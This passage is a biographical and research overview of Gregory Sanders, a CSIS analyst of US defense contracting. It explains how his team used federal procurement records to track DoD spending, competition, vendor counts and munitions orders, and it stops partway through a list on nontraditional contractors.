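# Gregory Sanders: Career and Research on US Defense Contracting

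## Education, posts at CSIS and the records he works with

Gregory Sanders is an American analyst of defense acquisition, the process by which the US Department of Defense (DoD, called the Department of War in official documents of 2026) develops and buys weapons, other goods and services. He spent at least fifteen years at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonprofit policy research institute in Washington. For most of that time he was deputy director of its Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group (DIIG), which studies the defense industrial base, the companies and government plants that supply the DoD. By 2026 he was working in the Pentagon's Joint Production Accelerator Cell. At CSIS he worked mainly with the government's public records of its contracts, which he and his colleagues used to produce an annual series, *Defense Acquisition Trends*.

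Contract records matter to people who judge defense policy because so much of that policy consists of buying things. Contracts made up 49 percent of DoD spending in 2013, down from 53 percent the year before, according to Inside Government Contracts' *CSIS Report Exposes Dramatic Decreases in DOD Contract Spending in 2013* (2014). Defense accounted for nearly 70 percent of all federal contract dollars between 2000 and 2012, according to CSIS's *DoD Contracts Report*. When a defense secretary promises more competition or Congress passes a law to favor small firms, contract records are one of the few public sources outsiders can use to check whether the buying changed.

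The records also cover purchases that rarely make the news. Hunter, Sanders and Ellman (2015) noted in *Analysis of Defense Products Contract Trends, 1990–2014* that earlier research had concentrated on large, high-profile weapons programs, although perhaps as much as half of the money the DoD committed to products was unrelated to them. Services, from clerical work to vehicle maintenance, had received even less attention. Berteau, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2012) found in *U.S. Department of Defense Services Contract Spending and the Supporting Industrial Base* that services cost just under $200 billion in 2011, more than half of all DoD contract spending.

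Sanders has made fairly modest claims for this evidence. The DoD asked for measures of progress when it published its first National Defense Industrial Strategy. In *Defense Acquisition Trends 2023*, Sanders, Sockwell and Buda (2024) replied that much of the necessary information is not public, such as the supply-chain data on 110 weapons systems that the deputy secretary of defense had requested in February 2023. They wrote that public contract data could still help locate problems and show movement toward the strategy's goals. An earlier study by Hunter, Sanders and colleagues, *Measuring the Outcomes of Acquisition Reform by Major DoD Components*, defined the limits more sharply. They counted a reform as successful if the contracts showed the outcome it aimed for, such as more competition, but their data could not show whether weapons then cost less, arrived sooner or worked better.

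### Education and titles

Sanders holds a master's degree in international studies from the University of Denver and two bachelor's degrees from the University of Maryland, one in government and politics and one in computer science, according to the biography in his 2024 paper for the annual acquisition symposium of the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. (His 2012 symposium biography lists the master's as "international relations"; later ones list "international studies".) He has used his computer science training extensively. In 2012 his work included data visualization and ways to draw compact charts and maps from complex data. By 2022 he was managing a research team and working in SQL Server, a database program, and R, a statistical programming language (Sanders and Holderness, *Defense Acquisition Trends 2022*, 2022).

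Sanders was at CSIS by February 2009, when he was named with David Berteau and Guy Ben-Ari on the executive summary of *Structure and Dynamics of the U.S. Federal Professional Services Industrial Base, 1995–2007* (2009). The summary doesn't list his title, so his first post remains unknown. CSIS had been tracking the services industry for three years by then, but he may have joined after that work began.

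Sanders was a fellow by April 2012, and the program for CSIS's *DoD Contract Trends Report Release* (2013), a public event that December, still lists him as one. The slides for Sanders (2015), *Measuring the Outcomes of Acquisition Reform by Major DoD Components*, dated September 30, 2015, give his title as deputy director. The full report of the same name, due later that day according to the slides, lists him only as a fellow. He was also listed only as a fellow in April 2015, so he was probably promoted between spring and September, too late for the report's title page. CSIS's web page for *Structure and Dynamics of the U.S. Federal Professional Services Industrial Base, 1995-2009*, by Sanders, Morrow and colleagues, now labels him a former deputy director and a senior fellow. His April 2024 biography still lists him as a fellow, so he became a senior fellow after that.

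| Date of document | Title at CSIS | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | None given | Berteau and colleagues, services summary |
| April 2012 | Fellow | Berteau and colleagues, symposium paper |
| December 2013 | Fellow | CSIS, event program |
| April 2015 | Fellow, managing a team | Hunter and colleagues, symposium paper |
| September 30, 2015 | Deputy Director and Fellow | Sanders, slides |
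| May 2022 | Fellow and Deputy Director | Sanders and Holderness, symposium paper |
| April 2024 | Fellow and Deputy Director | Sanders and colleagues, symposium paper |
| Undated, after April 2024 | Senior Fellow; former Deputy Director | Sanders and colleagues, CSIS web page |

Federal News Network's *Pentagon Solutions*, an undated radio report, calls Sanders "a senior fellow." In it, he and Ben-Ari, then the group's deputy director, discuss a CSIS contract report released in September. Defense Industry Daily's *Rapid Fire September 19, 2012* (2012) noted the publication of such a report, and ClearanceJobs (2012) quoted Ben-Ari on CSIS's new contract figures that October. The next two annual reports came out in December 2013 and October 2014, so the broadcast probably dates from autumn 2012, though an earlier autumn is possible. CSIS's own documents list Sanders as a fellow both before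 and after that, so the broadcaster most likely got his title wrong.

### The group and its directors

The group was still called DIIG in December 2012, when that name appeared on the cover of Berteau, Ben-Ari and colleagues' *An Analysis of Department of Defense Services Contract Trends, 1990–2011* (2012). A year later the same people were working as the National Security Program on Industry and Resources, and by April 2015 CSIS had restored the old name. A search for "DIIG" will miss some of Sanders's work from 2013 and 2014.

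*The Defense Budget and Defense Industry Finance* identifies David Berteau as the group's director in 2010. He had served under four defense secretaries, including four years as principal deputy assistant secretary for production and logistics. According to CSIS's profile *Andrew Hunter*, Hunter took over in late 2014 directly from the DoD, where he had been chief of staff to two acquisition chiefs and then head of the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, which met urgent requests from troops in the field. Cynthia Cook, director from November 2021, had been a senior management scientist at the research organization RAND since 1997, according to her GlobalNET biography.

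In July 2025 CSIS renamed the group the Center for the Industrial Base and made Jerry McGinn its first director (CSIS, 2025). He had run a center for government contracting at George Mason University and, before that, had been the senior career official in the DoD's industrial base policy office, according to CSIS's profile *Jerry McGinn*.

Sanders rarely published alone, and most of the findings linked with his name are the work of a team. Ben-Ari was a frequent early co-author. Rhys McCormick was a research assistant when he led the writing of the 2015 reform study, and was a fellow himself by the time he and Sanders published *Defense Acquisition Trends 2019*.

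### What a contract record contains

The team's main source is the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the official record of federal contracts. It covers unclassified prime contracts, those the government signs directly with a supplier, above a reporting threshold. The threshold was $25,000 before the mid-2000s and $2,500 for most of the years in the team's early work.

To see what the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS) records, suppose that the Army agrees in October 2020 to buy field radios from a manufacturer. The contract could be worth $100 million over five years if the Army uses every option, but at signing the Army commits only $20 million, for the first batch. That $20 million is an obligation, money the government has legally bound itself to spend. FPDS gains one entry, which lists the buyer, the seller, the date, a product code, the number of bids, the pricing method and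 the $20 million. The entry counts toward fiscal year 2021 because the federal fiscal year starts on October 1.

The manufacturer might receive $8 million of the $20 million in the first year and the other $12 million in the second, as it ships the radios. Those payments are outlays, which an obligations chart does not include. The chart also excludes the $5 million that the manufacturer pays a battery maker, because that is a subcontract. If the Army commits another $22 million in fiscal year 2023, that commitment appears as a second entry in FPDS.

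Because obligations follow the timing of purchasing decisions, they are a good measure of demand but a poor guide to how busy a factory is. For example, the F-35 fighter's program office placed an order in fiscal year 2020 that covered several years of purchases, and its obligations then fell from $35.1 billion to $9.7 billion in a single year. Sanders and Holderness attributed much of the Navy's apparent decline that year to this kind of "lumpy" ordering, and warned against interpreting the decline as a strategic choice.

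Prices change too. If they rose 10 percent between 2021 and 2023, the first radio order of $20 million equals $22 million in 2023 dollars, and the second order represents no growth at all. Figures converted like this are in constant dollars. The arithmetic is one multiplication:

constant-dollar amount = original amount × (price index in the base year ÷ price index in the year of the contract)

Sanders and his colleagues adjust for inflation using the price index from the White House budget office. The adjustment can change headline figures considerably. In the 2009 summary, Berteau and colleagues put federal spending on professional services in 1995 at $102 billion. The edition that ran to 2009, the first in that series to correct for inflation, put the 1995 figure at $137 billion in 2009 dollars. Spending reached $280 billion in 2009, so the corrected growth rate was 5.2 percent a year,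 compared with about 7.5 percent from the uncorrected starting point. The base year also changes between reports (they use 2011, 2013, 2014, 2020 and 2023 dollars), so a chart that combines unconverted figures from two editions will show false growth.

The Army might also want ten experimental radios from a start-up that has never dealt with the standard procurement rules. It could pay the firm $3 million under Other Transaction Authority (OTA), which allows agreements outside those rules, often for prototypes. These agreements are legally neither contracts nor grants. They allow flexible payment terms and can attract firms that would otherwise stay away, but Sanders and colleagues point out that officials must tailor each one, which takes more work and training than a routine contract.

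The team downloads OTA records separately from contract records and considers the OTA records reliable only from fiscal year 2015. The 2022 paper therefore left them out of most of its charts, while the 2024 paper included them alongside contracts in its totals for research and production. A chart without OTA records would show the Army's $20 million for radios but omit the $3 million for prototypes, which is the newer and perhaps more interesting purchase.

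### From raw entries to usable data

Each FPDS entry has over 200 fields. Berteau and colleagues kept 56 of them for their 2012 study of services, which covered more than 3 million contract actions (single entries, such as a new order or a change to an old one). They ran trial searches for blank or wrongly entered data, compared the totals with a commercial database from Bloomberg, and checked some large contracts against the DoD's own reporting forms. They stored the data in a custom-built Microsoft Access file. A decade later, the group had its own database covering 1990 to 2021.

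The official codes do not group purchases as a policy reader would want, so the team built its own categories. In *Defense Contracting Trends by Platform Portfolio* (2014), Berteau, McCormick and Sanders divided contracts among ten "platform portfolios", such as aircraft, land vehicles, and ships and submarines. They sorted each contract by the DoD code for the type of weapon it supports or, where that code was missing or too general, by the code for the product or service itself. The aircraft total therefore includes repairs and program management support as well as new planes, so it is closer to what the DoD spends on military aviation than a total for new planes alone.

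Sorting the records cannot fill all their gaps. They omit classified contracts, which CSIS estimated in 2014 made up as much as 10 percent of DoD contract spending. This affects some services more than others. Defense Industry Daily singled out the Air Force as a heavy user of classified contracts, and Sanders and Holderness allowed that its spending, which appeared flat in 2021, might have risen. The records also have no separate label for emergency war funding. Agencies keep revising old entries, so the total for a past year can differ between two reports even before any adjustment for prices. When the agency that runs the military's grocery stores stopped reporting most of its contracts in 2013, worth about $5 billion a year, Hunter, Sanders and Ellman removed the agency from every year of their data so that the missing contracts would not look like a drop in spending.

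The records are weakest for the 1990s. Hunter and colleagues found that FPDS totals for 1990 to 1994 were about $20 billion a year lower than those in the DoD's older contract forms, a gap equal to roughly a sixth of all its contract obligations. Some large contracts were missing from FPDS. The team switched to the older forms for that decade, but the 1994 data listed nearly all Army contracts under other parts of the DoD, an error they could only partly correct. They still judged the data as a whole good enough for studying trends. That seems fair for long-run trends across the entire department, but much less so for the Army in 1994.

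New kinds of weapons can't be counted until someone creates a code for them. In 2022 FPDS had one product code for uncrewed aircraft, but none for uncrewed ships or ground vehicles, or for research or services connected with any of the three. Sanders and Holderness found only $2.5 billion of spending on remotely crewed systems in fiscal year 2021, and suspected that the rest was classified or filed under something else.

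## Contract trends and acquisition reform, to 2021

Sanders and his colleagues rely on the codes in each record to work out what a contract was for, so missing codes are a serious problem for them. An engine, a repair job and a team of management consultants for the same fighter jet all have different product or service codes, so a search by those codes alone would not group the fighter's costs together. In their 2014 paper on platform portfolios, Berteau and colleagues set out a way to group such costs.

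### Sorting contracts by weapon

The team first sorted contracts by the code for the type of weapon, which the DoD calls the claimant program code. If a contract had no claimant code, or had one such as "services" or "subsistence" that did not identify a type of weapon, the team used its product or service code instead. For example, that code would place a contract to maintain office buildings in the facilities and construction portfolio. Contracts with missing or contradictory information went into a separate "unlabeled" group.

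Seven of the ten portfolios have a clear subject: land vehicles, aircraft (including drones), ships and submarines, weapons and ammunition, missiles and space systems, facilities and construction, and electronics and communications. The other three cover the remaining products, services and research. The team warned that the definitions might change, and by 2020 CSIS was counting space systems, missile defense, and ordnance and missiles separately. Its later figures for space are therefore not comparable with the 2014 totals for "missile and space systems".

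Besides having the general limits of FPDS, the method relies on the government's contract labels, which can differ from a company's. The government may record a support contract as a product while the company regards it as a service. Because the team used the government's label, a CSIS chart and the company's own accounts can show different amounts of service work.

### Who gets the money

At the same symposium, Berteau, Ellman and colleagues (2014) sorted vendors by size in *U.S. Department of Defense Contract Spending and the Supporting Industrial Base, 2000–2013*. They accepted the government's designation of a firm as small unless they knew that a larger company owned it. Firms with annual revenue above $3 billion from all sources counted as large, and the rest were medium. They also defined "effective competition" as a competed contract that drew at least two offers, reasoning that a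 competition with one bidder is unlikely to bring the expected benefits.

Defense Daily's *CSIS Reports Indicates Market Share Among Defense Contractors Broadening*, an undated article from Berteau's years at CSIS, reported that large contractors' share of Pentagon purchases had fallen over the previous decade. Sanders told the publication that the data seemed to indicate "a larger range of vendors becoming involved", somewhat contrary to the common worry that the money was going increasingly to the largest contractors.

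Defense Daily's *Top Defense Contractors Fared Better Under Sequestration Than Rest Of Industry* reported that the six largest contractors lost far less than the rest of the industry after the automatic budget cuts known as sequestration took effect in 2013. Sanders's team had little data on work below the level of prime contracts, because the available subcontract records added up to much less than the work that subcontractors were probably doing.

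### The start of *Defense Acquisition Trends*

After Andrew Hunter succeeded Berteau, the group combined its annual contract statistics with more discussion of policy. The result was *Defense Acquisition Trends, 2015* (Ellman, Hunter and colleagues, 2016), with Sanders as one of four principal authors. The report was organized around what the DoD was buying, how and from whom, as were later editions.

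They tested a common fear that budget cuts would force the DoD to "eat its seed corn" by sacrificing early research. Contracts for research and development fell 43 percent between 2009 and 2014, but those for basic and applied research fell only 22 percent. Contracts for system development, the late stage in which a company turns a design into a weapon ready for production, collapsed as old programs ended or moved into production and the DoD struggled to start new ones. The researchers called this a five-year trough in the weapons pipeline. It was deepest in the Army, whose total contract obligations fell 52 percent over the same period.

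They found that the rate of effective competition for DoD contracts had hardly changed despite years of pressure from Congress and the Pentagon to raise it. The group already expected slow results because of the 2015 reform study that Sanders directed with Hunter. Ellman and colleagues cited the study when they urged patience with that year's reforms, which included a law giving the military services more authority over their own programs. Changes in acquisition policy take years to show up in contracts, and few clearly affect how the system performs.

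The findings on vendors gave some support to Sanders's earlier remark. Small firms' share of contract obligations rose from 16 percent in 2013 to 19 percent in 2014, the highest in the period studied. The five largest contractors' share of research and development contracts fell from 63 percent in 2006 to 41 percent in 2014. The authors attributed most of this fall to a shortage of big development programs, which those five companies usually win, so it is weaker evidence of a broader market. In Silicon Valley they found a few steady suppliers, such as Hewlett Packard, and a changing group of smaller firms. They inferred that small technology companies had trouble staying in the defense market as well as entering it.

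The report also correctly forecast that contract spending would reach its low point in or near fiscal year 2015, a prediction Defense News used in its headline, *Report defense acquisition hits bottom but bounceback will be slow* (2016). The report considered it almost certain that contracts would recover more slowly than the defense budget as a whole, because pay, health care and other internal costs were absorbing more of the money, but contracts recovered faster. *Defense Acquisition Trends 2021* (McCormick and Sanders 2021) reports that defense spending grew 18 percent and contract obligations grew 41 percent between fiscal years 2015 and 2020.

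### The recovery, edition by edition

*Defense Acquisition Trends, 2016*, by Sanders, Johnson and colleagues, covered the turning point in obligations, which rose from $278 billion to $296 billion, the first increase since 2008 (Defense News, *Defense spending up but new program pipeline thin report finds*). It also looked at the future of international joint development programs, in which countries develop a weapon together. McCormick and Sanders continued the series in 2018 with a preliminary paper, *Defense Acquisition Trends 2017*.

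McCormick, Samantha Cohen, Sanders and Hunter wrote the 2018 edition, according to *Major Defense Reports*, a reading list from the nonprofit research organization MITRE. Censer (2018) reported in *DOD contract obligations have gone up, but mostly benefited largest contractors* that obligations grew 13 percent during the recovery between fiscal years 2015 and 2017, and that the five largest contractors took most of the gain. Contracts for products grew 22 percent, while contracts for services grew only 5 percent.

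McCormick was the sole author of the first paper in CSIS's *Defense Acquisition Trends 2020*, so its findings belong to Sanders's group more than to Sanders himself. McCormick found that contract obligations rose 4 percent in fiscal year 2019, from $365.4 billion to $381.2 billion. The bigger change was in how the DoD developed technology. Obligations under OTA rose 75 percent in a year, to $7.7 billion, while ordinary contracts for late-stage development stayed flat at about $4.1 billion. McCormick concluded that OTA agreements were replacing traditional acquisition, but that it was unclear whether the change would last. He also doubted that every prototype could go straight into production, because a prototype does not have to be easy to maintain in the field and a firm that can build one may not be able to run a large factory.

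The exact percentages for OTA growth are unreliable because the published figures conflict, but the growth is too large for such errors to explain. A year later McCormick and Sanders put the 2019 total at $6.6 billion, more than $1 billion below the earlier figure, although they were using 2020 dollars, which should have made it slightly higher. For 2020, they gave $14.1 billion for all OTA agreements but $14.8 billion for the research agreements alone. The potential value of the agreements, counting every option, had risen only 1 percent in 2020, which suggested to McCormick and Sanders that growth might slow.

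Sanders helped lead the book-length 2021 edition, *Defense acquisition trends 2021* (Sanders, Jang and Holderness, 2022). He worked with Won Joon Jang, a visiting fellow from a South Korean economics institute, and Alexander Holderness, then a research intern. They first published their main findings in CSIS's *2021 Defense Acquisition Trends*. DoD contract obligations reached $421.3 billion in fiscal year 2020, nearly 58 percent of the money the department had authority to commit.

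They asked whether this money had followed the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which prioritized competition with China and Russia and technologies such as space systems and cyber defense. They found that it partly had. Spending on aircraft rose by $13.1 billion in a year and spending on ships and submarines by $6 billion, but unclassified spending on space systems and on electronics each fell 2 percent. Classified contracts might show a different pattern, especially in space. The Navy's 20 percent rise is partly due to record-keeping, because FPDS lists every F-35 order under the Navy, including orders for the Air Force's planes.

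By 2020, Sanders's early remark about a larger range of vendors was no longer accurate. The five largest contractors' share of obligations had risen six percentage points during the recovery, to 36 percent, and the number of vendors had dropped 10 percent in one year. Nearly half of all obligations went to contracts the DoD awarded without competition, the highest share in two decades. Foreign sales explain part of this, since any competition for them takes place in the buying country. The big five had a smaller role in OTA agreements, but much of the growth in these agreements in 2020 was money for the response to Covid-19. The authors concluded that analysts would need new ways to follow OTA agreements, because the existing reporting tools suited large weapons programs.

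### Measuring how contracts turn out

The annual reports mostly covered what the DoD ordered. To study how the orders turned out, Sanders and Hunter needed signs of success or failure, which FPDS does not record directly. In a 2015 study of fixed-price contracts, under which the vendor receives an agreed price whatever its costs, Sanders used two signs that could be found in FPDS, whether the government terminated a contract and whether it raised the contract's cost ceiling. Ellman and colleagues, summarizing the results, wrote that the government terminated fixed-price contracts about twice as often as contracts that reimburse the vendor's costs. Because most terminations and ceiling increases occurred in large or long contracts, Ellman and colleagues advised against rebuilding the whole acquisition system to address them.

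The most detailed of these studies applied the same approach to services. Sanders, Roberts and colleagues (2019) wrote the first full version, *Measuring Service Contract Performance*, under Hunter's direction. The print edition, under the same title, is Hunter, Sanders and Huitink (2021). The researchers wanted to know when service contracts run into trouble and when they go well. Earlier researchers, relying mainly on surveys and case studies, had linked performance to the complexity of the service, the skill of the government office managing the contract, and that office's relationship with the vendor.

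The team collected 1.3 million DoD service contracts and task orders (individual orders under a broader contract) completed in fiscal years 2008 to 2015. They had to drop about a quarter because of missing data. They then looked for these outcomes:

- **Exercised options.** An option is extra work, often another year of service, that the government may buy but does not have to. Among contracts with options, 68 percent had at least some exercised, and about three-quarters of those went on to have all of them exercised. The team treated this as a sign of satisfaction.
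- **Ceiling breaches.** A breach is a change order that raises the contract's maximum cost. About 6 percent of service contracts had one, compared with about 1 percent of DoD contracts overall.
- **Terminations.** The government ended 1.9 percent of the contracts early, in whole or in part.

FPDS does not measure complexity, skill or trust, so the team used substitutes. They estimated complexity from the average salary in the industry and the annual charge to the government per full-time worker. They estimated an office's skill from its experience with the same type of service and its use of performance-based contracts, which specify results instead of methods. They estimated trust between an office and a vendor from the number of years they had done business in the past seven, and the number of contract actions they had shared in the previous year.

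Their model is a multilevel logistic regression, a method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome when the cases fall into groups. In simplified form:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + group adjustments

Here p is the chance of an outcome such as termination, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of that outcome. Each x is a measure, such as years of shared history or the contract's size, length, pricing or number of bidders, and each b is the estimated effect of that measure. The group adjustments allow for differences between offices, agencies, industries, countries and starting years, so that an office with unusually many terminations does not distort the other estimates.

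An odds ratio is the number by which the odds multiply when a measure rises by one unit, and it equals the mathematical constant e raised to the power b. For shared history and terminations, b is −0.28 and the odds ratio is 0.76. One unit of shared history is about 4.8 years, so a vendor with roughly five more years of history has 24 percent lower odds of termination. The paper gives 34 percent, which does not match its odds ratio. For a contract with an average termination risk of 1.9 percent, 24 percent lower odds would mean a risk of about 1.4 percent.

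| Measure | Some options exercised | All options exercised | Ceiling breach | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of shared history | 1.30 | 1.16 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Contract actions in previous year | No clear link | 0.80 | 1.56 | No clear link |
| Office's experience with the service | 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Office's use of performance-based contracts | 0.85 | No clear link | 1.08 | No clear link |
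| Annual charge per worker | No clear link | 0.94 | 1.06 | No clear link |
| Average industry salary | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

A good result is a number above 1 for options and below 1 for breaches and terminations. Only years of shared history had a good result in every column. Offices with more experience of a service had more breaches and terminations, the opposite of what the team expected. The team concluded that its proxies for skill had probably failed to capture it.

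Yet the office clearly matters. Based on the variation the team reported, an office one standard deviation above average has about three and a half times the average odds of a ceiling breach, a much larger difference than any in the table. The team could not explain this difference because the DoD does not publish staffing figures for individual contracting offices. In its summary, *Measuring Service Contract Performance*, CSIS argued that more openness about those offices could help make the case for investing in them.

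The finding on shared history doesn't prove that familiarity improves a contract, because offices may keep the vendors that already perform well. The team also suggested that an office dependent on one vendor might exercise its options and avoid terminations because it has no alternative. The outcome measures are rough too. Both sides often expect a yearly option to be exercised routinely, and a termination can follow from a rival's successful protest rather than poor work. Contracts with incentive fees had mixed results, with 64 percent lower odds of termination than firm-fixed-price contracts but almost 11 times the odds of a ceiling breach.

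Even so, the result is awkward for a department that wants new suppliers, because a newcomer has no shared history. Sanders and colleagues suggested mentoring and other support that continues after a firm wins its first contract. They also cited a 2018 CSIS study by Cohen that found the number of new entrants was falling.

Hunter, Sanders and Huitink found fewer contract terminations in concentrated industries but no consistent pattern in ceiling breaches. In *Use of Incentives in Performance-Based Logistics Contracting* (2017), Sanders, Ellman and colleagues studied incentives in maintenance and supply contracts that pay for results. Sanders, Hunter and colleagues worked on labeling contracts that respond to wars and natural disasters, so that outsiders could track emergency spending.

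In *Measuring the Impact of Sequestration and the Drawdown* (2017), McCormick, Hunter and Sanders studied how budget cuts affected suppliers. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group with an interest in the result, co-produced the study. According to an account on SD Québec's website, the researchers found heavy turnover among suppliers but could not tell whether the missing firms had left defense work or become subcontractors.

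## War production and the supplier base, 2022 to 2024

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed what Sanders looked for in the contract records. In their May 2022 slides, Sanders and Holderness asked how the DoD's purchasing priorities and its approach to the industrial base had shifted, much as in earlier editions. Sanders subtitled his May 2024 paper "Meeting the Challenge of Production?" and compared the records with the goals of the National Defense Industrial Strategy, which called for more factory capacity, more suppliers and a wider range of contract types. He wanted to know whether the DoD's orders had begun to reflect the war's heavy use of shells and missiles.

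### Two years without a surge

Sanders and Holderness could not answer that in their May 2022 paper because its data ended in September 2021, five months before Russia invaded Ukraine. They reported that obligations for ordnance and missiles had fallen 20 percent in fiscal year 2021, and predicted that they would grow as the DoD replaced the weapons it was giving to Ukraine. They also found that the largest purchases were taking longer to arrange. For orders above $30 million under contracts with a single company, the median wait between the request for offers and the signed order rose from 50 days in fiscal year 2019 to 115 days in fiscal year 2021.

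In a late 2023 brief, Sanders and colleagues found that ordnance and missile obligations had fallen another 12.8 percent in fiscal year 2022, to $20.5 billion, even though that year included the first seven months of the war in Ukraine. Part of the drop came from Trident II, a submarine-launched nuclear missile unrelated to the war. But obligations for the Guided Multiple Launch Rocket System, a precision rocket, also fell, from $1.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

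The main reason was that the United States sent weapons under Presidential Drawdown Authority, which lets a president transfer arms from existing American stocks. A drawdown involves no purchase, so nothing appears in FPDS until the DoD orders a replacement. In his May 2023 slides, Sanders counted $20.7 billion of goods and services in 36 drawdowns between August 2021 and April 2023. For fiscal year 2022, the government reported only $432.5 million of obligations for its Ukraine support mission. FPDS also omits some of the direct government spending on expanding production, such as awards under Title III of the Defense Production Act.

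Ordnance and missile obligations rose 54 percent in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023. Sanders told the symposium that the demand signal "has at last arrived", but warned that a few large contracts can distort a single quarter. Second-quarter data supported his assessment. By the middle of the fiscal year, the DoD had obligated nearly $14.5 billion for ordnance and missiles, about 71 percent of the previous year's total. It had also obligated more for the guided rocket than in any full year on record.

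### What the DoD ordered in fiscal year 2023

The May 2024 paper covered the full year. Its fiscal year 2022 figures are slightly higher than the earlier brief's because they are in 2023 dollars.

| Obligations, billions of 2023 dollars | FY2022 | FY2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts | 433.1 | 456.2 | +5.3% |
| Ordnance and missiles | 21.4 | 34.1 | +59% |
| Air and missile defense | about 14.4 | 12.6 | −13% |
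| Contracts that include foreign sales | 40.5 | 65.8 | +62% |
| Multi-year contracts | about 18.4 | nearly 26.0 | +41% |
| OTA agreements for prototypes | about 10.4 | 13.6 | +30% |
| OTA agreements for production | 1.1 | 2.1 | nearly doubled |

Ordnance and missile obligations rose by $12.7 billion to their highest level of the century, an increase equal to more than half of the net growth in all contracts.

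The overall growth of 5.3 percent came entirely from contracts with some foreign funding, which grew by $25.3 billion. Contracts without any fell slightly, from $392.6 billion to $390.4 billion. Sanders and colleagues attributed much of the foreign increase to the F-35 fighter, which accounted for $36.5 billion that year, 86 percent of it under contracts with a foreign portion. Those contracts also buy planes for American forces, so the figures do not show that allies paid for all the growth. The F-35's uneven ordering cycle did again affect the total. The Army's obligations fell 4.7 percent because the end of its Covid-19 purchases outweighed its new spending on munitions and land vehicles.

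By contrast, air and missile defense declined, which surprised the authors given its importance in Ukraine. They gave the decline as 13 percent in one place and 6.7 percent in another. The 13 percent figure is almost certainly right, because the previous brief put the category at $13.8 billion in 2022 dollars, or about $14.4 billion in 2023 dollars, and it fell to $12.6 billion.

One large order is not enough to persuade a company to build a factory, because another may never come. Multi-year procurement addresses this by having the DoD set out its expected purchases for several years and reimburse the company for its investments if it buys less. Congress must approve each program because the arrangement limits the DoD's freedom to change its plans. Total multi-year obligations of nearly $26 billion narrowly exceeded the previous high, from fiscal year 2021, but little of the money went to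 munitions. Obligations for ships and submarines more than doubled to $5.3 billion, largely because of one class of destroyer, while those for ordnance and missiles reached only $1.2 billion, or about 3.5 percent of all ordnance and missile obligations, compared with 3.1 percent a year earlier.

Munitions makers therefore had far more work but few long-term commitments. Sanders and colleagues acknowledged the danger, calling munitions "notorious for spikes in spending followed by rapid declines." They found some reassurance in public reports that the Army's production of 155-millimeter artillery shells had exceeded its initial projections. The paper's FPDS contract data could not have shown this because it covered private companies, not the government's own plants.

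Spending on OTA prototype agreements also recovered, returning to $13.6 billion after a drop that followed the pandemic. The recovery suggested that officials wanted the agreements for more than vaccines. Six organizations, including the Navy, the Air Force and the Space Development Agency, each obligated at least $400 million through OTA. The paper slightly overstates the prototype agreements' share of spending on research and prototypes, putting it at over 30 percent, when $13.6 billion is 24 percent of the $56.8 billion total it gives. Production agreements, one way to get a successful prototype to the troops, were still tiny compared with the $227.8 billion the DoD spent on products and production overall.

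### Fewer firms, but no smaller share for small business

The industrial strategy lists an increase in new suppliers as a sign of success. To establish a baseline, Sanders and colleagues counted the DoD's vendors back to fiscal year 2007. They included only firms with a contract above $10,000 in 2018 dollars, so that changes in the reporting threshold would not affect the count. They also grouped subsidiaries with their parent company where FPDS listed one. The total fell 39 percent, from 65,900 in fiscal year 2007 to 40,100 in 2023.

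They then sorted the firms by the largest federal contract each one held. Adding together their separate counts for small businesses and other firms gives this picture:

| Largest contract (2018 dollars) | Firms in 2007 | Firms in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $250,000 | 38,800 | 14,700 | −62% |
| $250,000 to $2 million | 13,200 | 9,000 | −32% |
| $2 million to $7.5 million | 6,200 | 5,200 | −16% |
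| $7.5 million or more | 7,700 | 11,300 | +47% |

The lowest band accounts for over 90 percent of the net decline. Its firms are numerous but receive very little of the money. If each of the 24,100 firms missing from that band had held one $250,000 contract, together they would have accounted for less than 2 percent of the DoD's obligations in 2023. Nearly three-quarters of all vendors that year had no contract as large as $7.5 million, and such vendors have never received more than 5 percent of the money since fiscal year 2012.

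Small businesses' share of obligations held up while thousands of them disappeared from the records. The share has been at least 18 percent every year since fiscal year 2014 and was 19.6 percent in 2022, tied for the highest on record. Money moved toward the more successful small firms. The number of firms that always counted as small and held a contract of at least $7.5 million nearly doubled, from 3,200 in 2007 to 6,100 in 2023.

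Sanders based his earlier remark to Defense Daily about "a larger range of vendors" on market shares. The total number of vendors was falling at the time, by 14,000 between 2007 and 2015. The remark was still accurate in one sense, because the number of firms with a contract of at least $7.5 million rose from 7,700 to 11,600 over the same years and has hardly changed since.

The table compares four separate snapshots and does not follow individual firms. A company that grew from a $200,000 contract to a $300,000 one left the lowest band without leaving defense work, and a company that became a subcontractor dropped out of the count. The totals also depend on the counting rules. An earlier CSIS count, which Sanders and Holderness quoted in 2022, put the number of vendors in fiscal year 2020 below 41,600, while the 2024 paper gives 44,100 for that year. Other analysts also report a decline.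 *How Not to Alienate Business Partners* (Schwartz and Johnson 2024) cites a Bloomberg analysis in which the number of small firms contracting with the DoD fell 5 percent in fiscal year 2021 and 7 percent in 2022.

One possible cause is the government's effort to buy common goods through large shared contracts, for which fewer vendors qualify. Sanders and Holderness found that contracts of this general type accounted for 39 percent of small vendors' defense obligations in fiscal year 2021, up from 33 percent in 2015. They thought the increase was too small to have had a decisive effect on the number of new entrants.

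Sanders and colleagues concluded that a simple count of suppliers would be a poor main measure for the strategy. Firms with tiny contracts would dominate the count, and it would reveal little about production capacity or whether commercial companies were entering the market.

### Estimating the money that goes to nontraditional contractors

For that last question, they tried something new, estimating how much the DoD spends with nontraditional defense contractors. The legal definition depends on the federal cost accounting standards, 19 rules on how a contractor measures its costs and charges them to government work. Many commercial companies avoid contracts that would require them to adopt these rules. Under section 3014 of title 10 of the US Code, a firm is nontraditional if it is not performing any DoD contract or subcontract "subject to full coverage" under the standards, and has not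 performed one for at least a year before the DoD asks for offers.

FPDS has no field for this status. It does have one for the cost accounting clause, which records whether a contract includes the clause, is exempt from it or has a waiver. Agencies stopped filling in that field for task orders in fiscal year 2011, so the team had to infer the missing values. For each unlabeled order, they checked whether the regulations offered an exemption:

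- The DoD bought a commercial product or service under commercial procedures.
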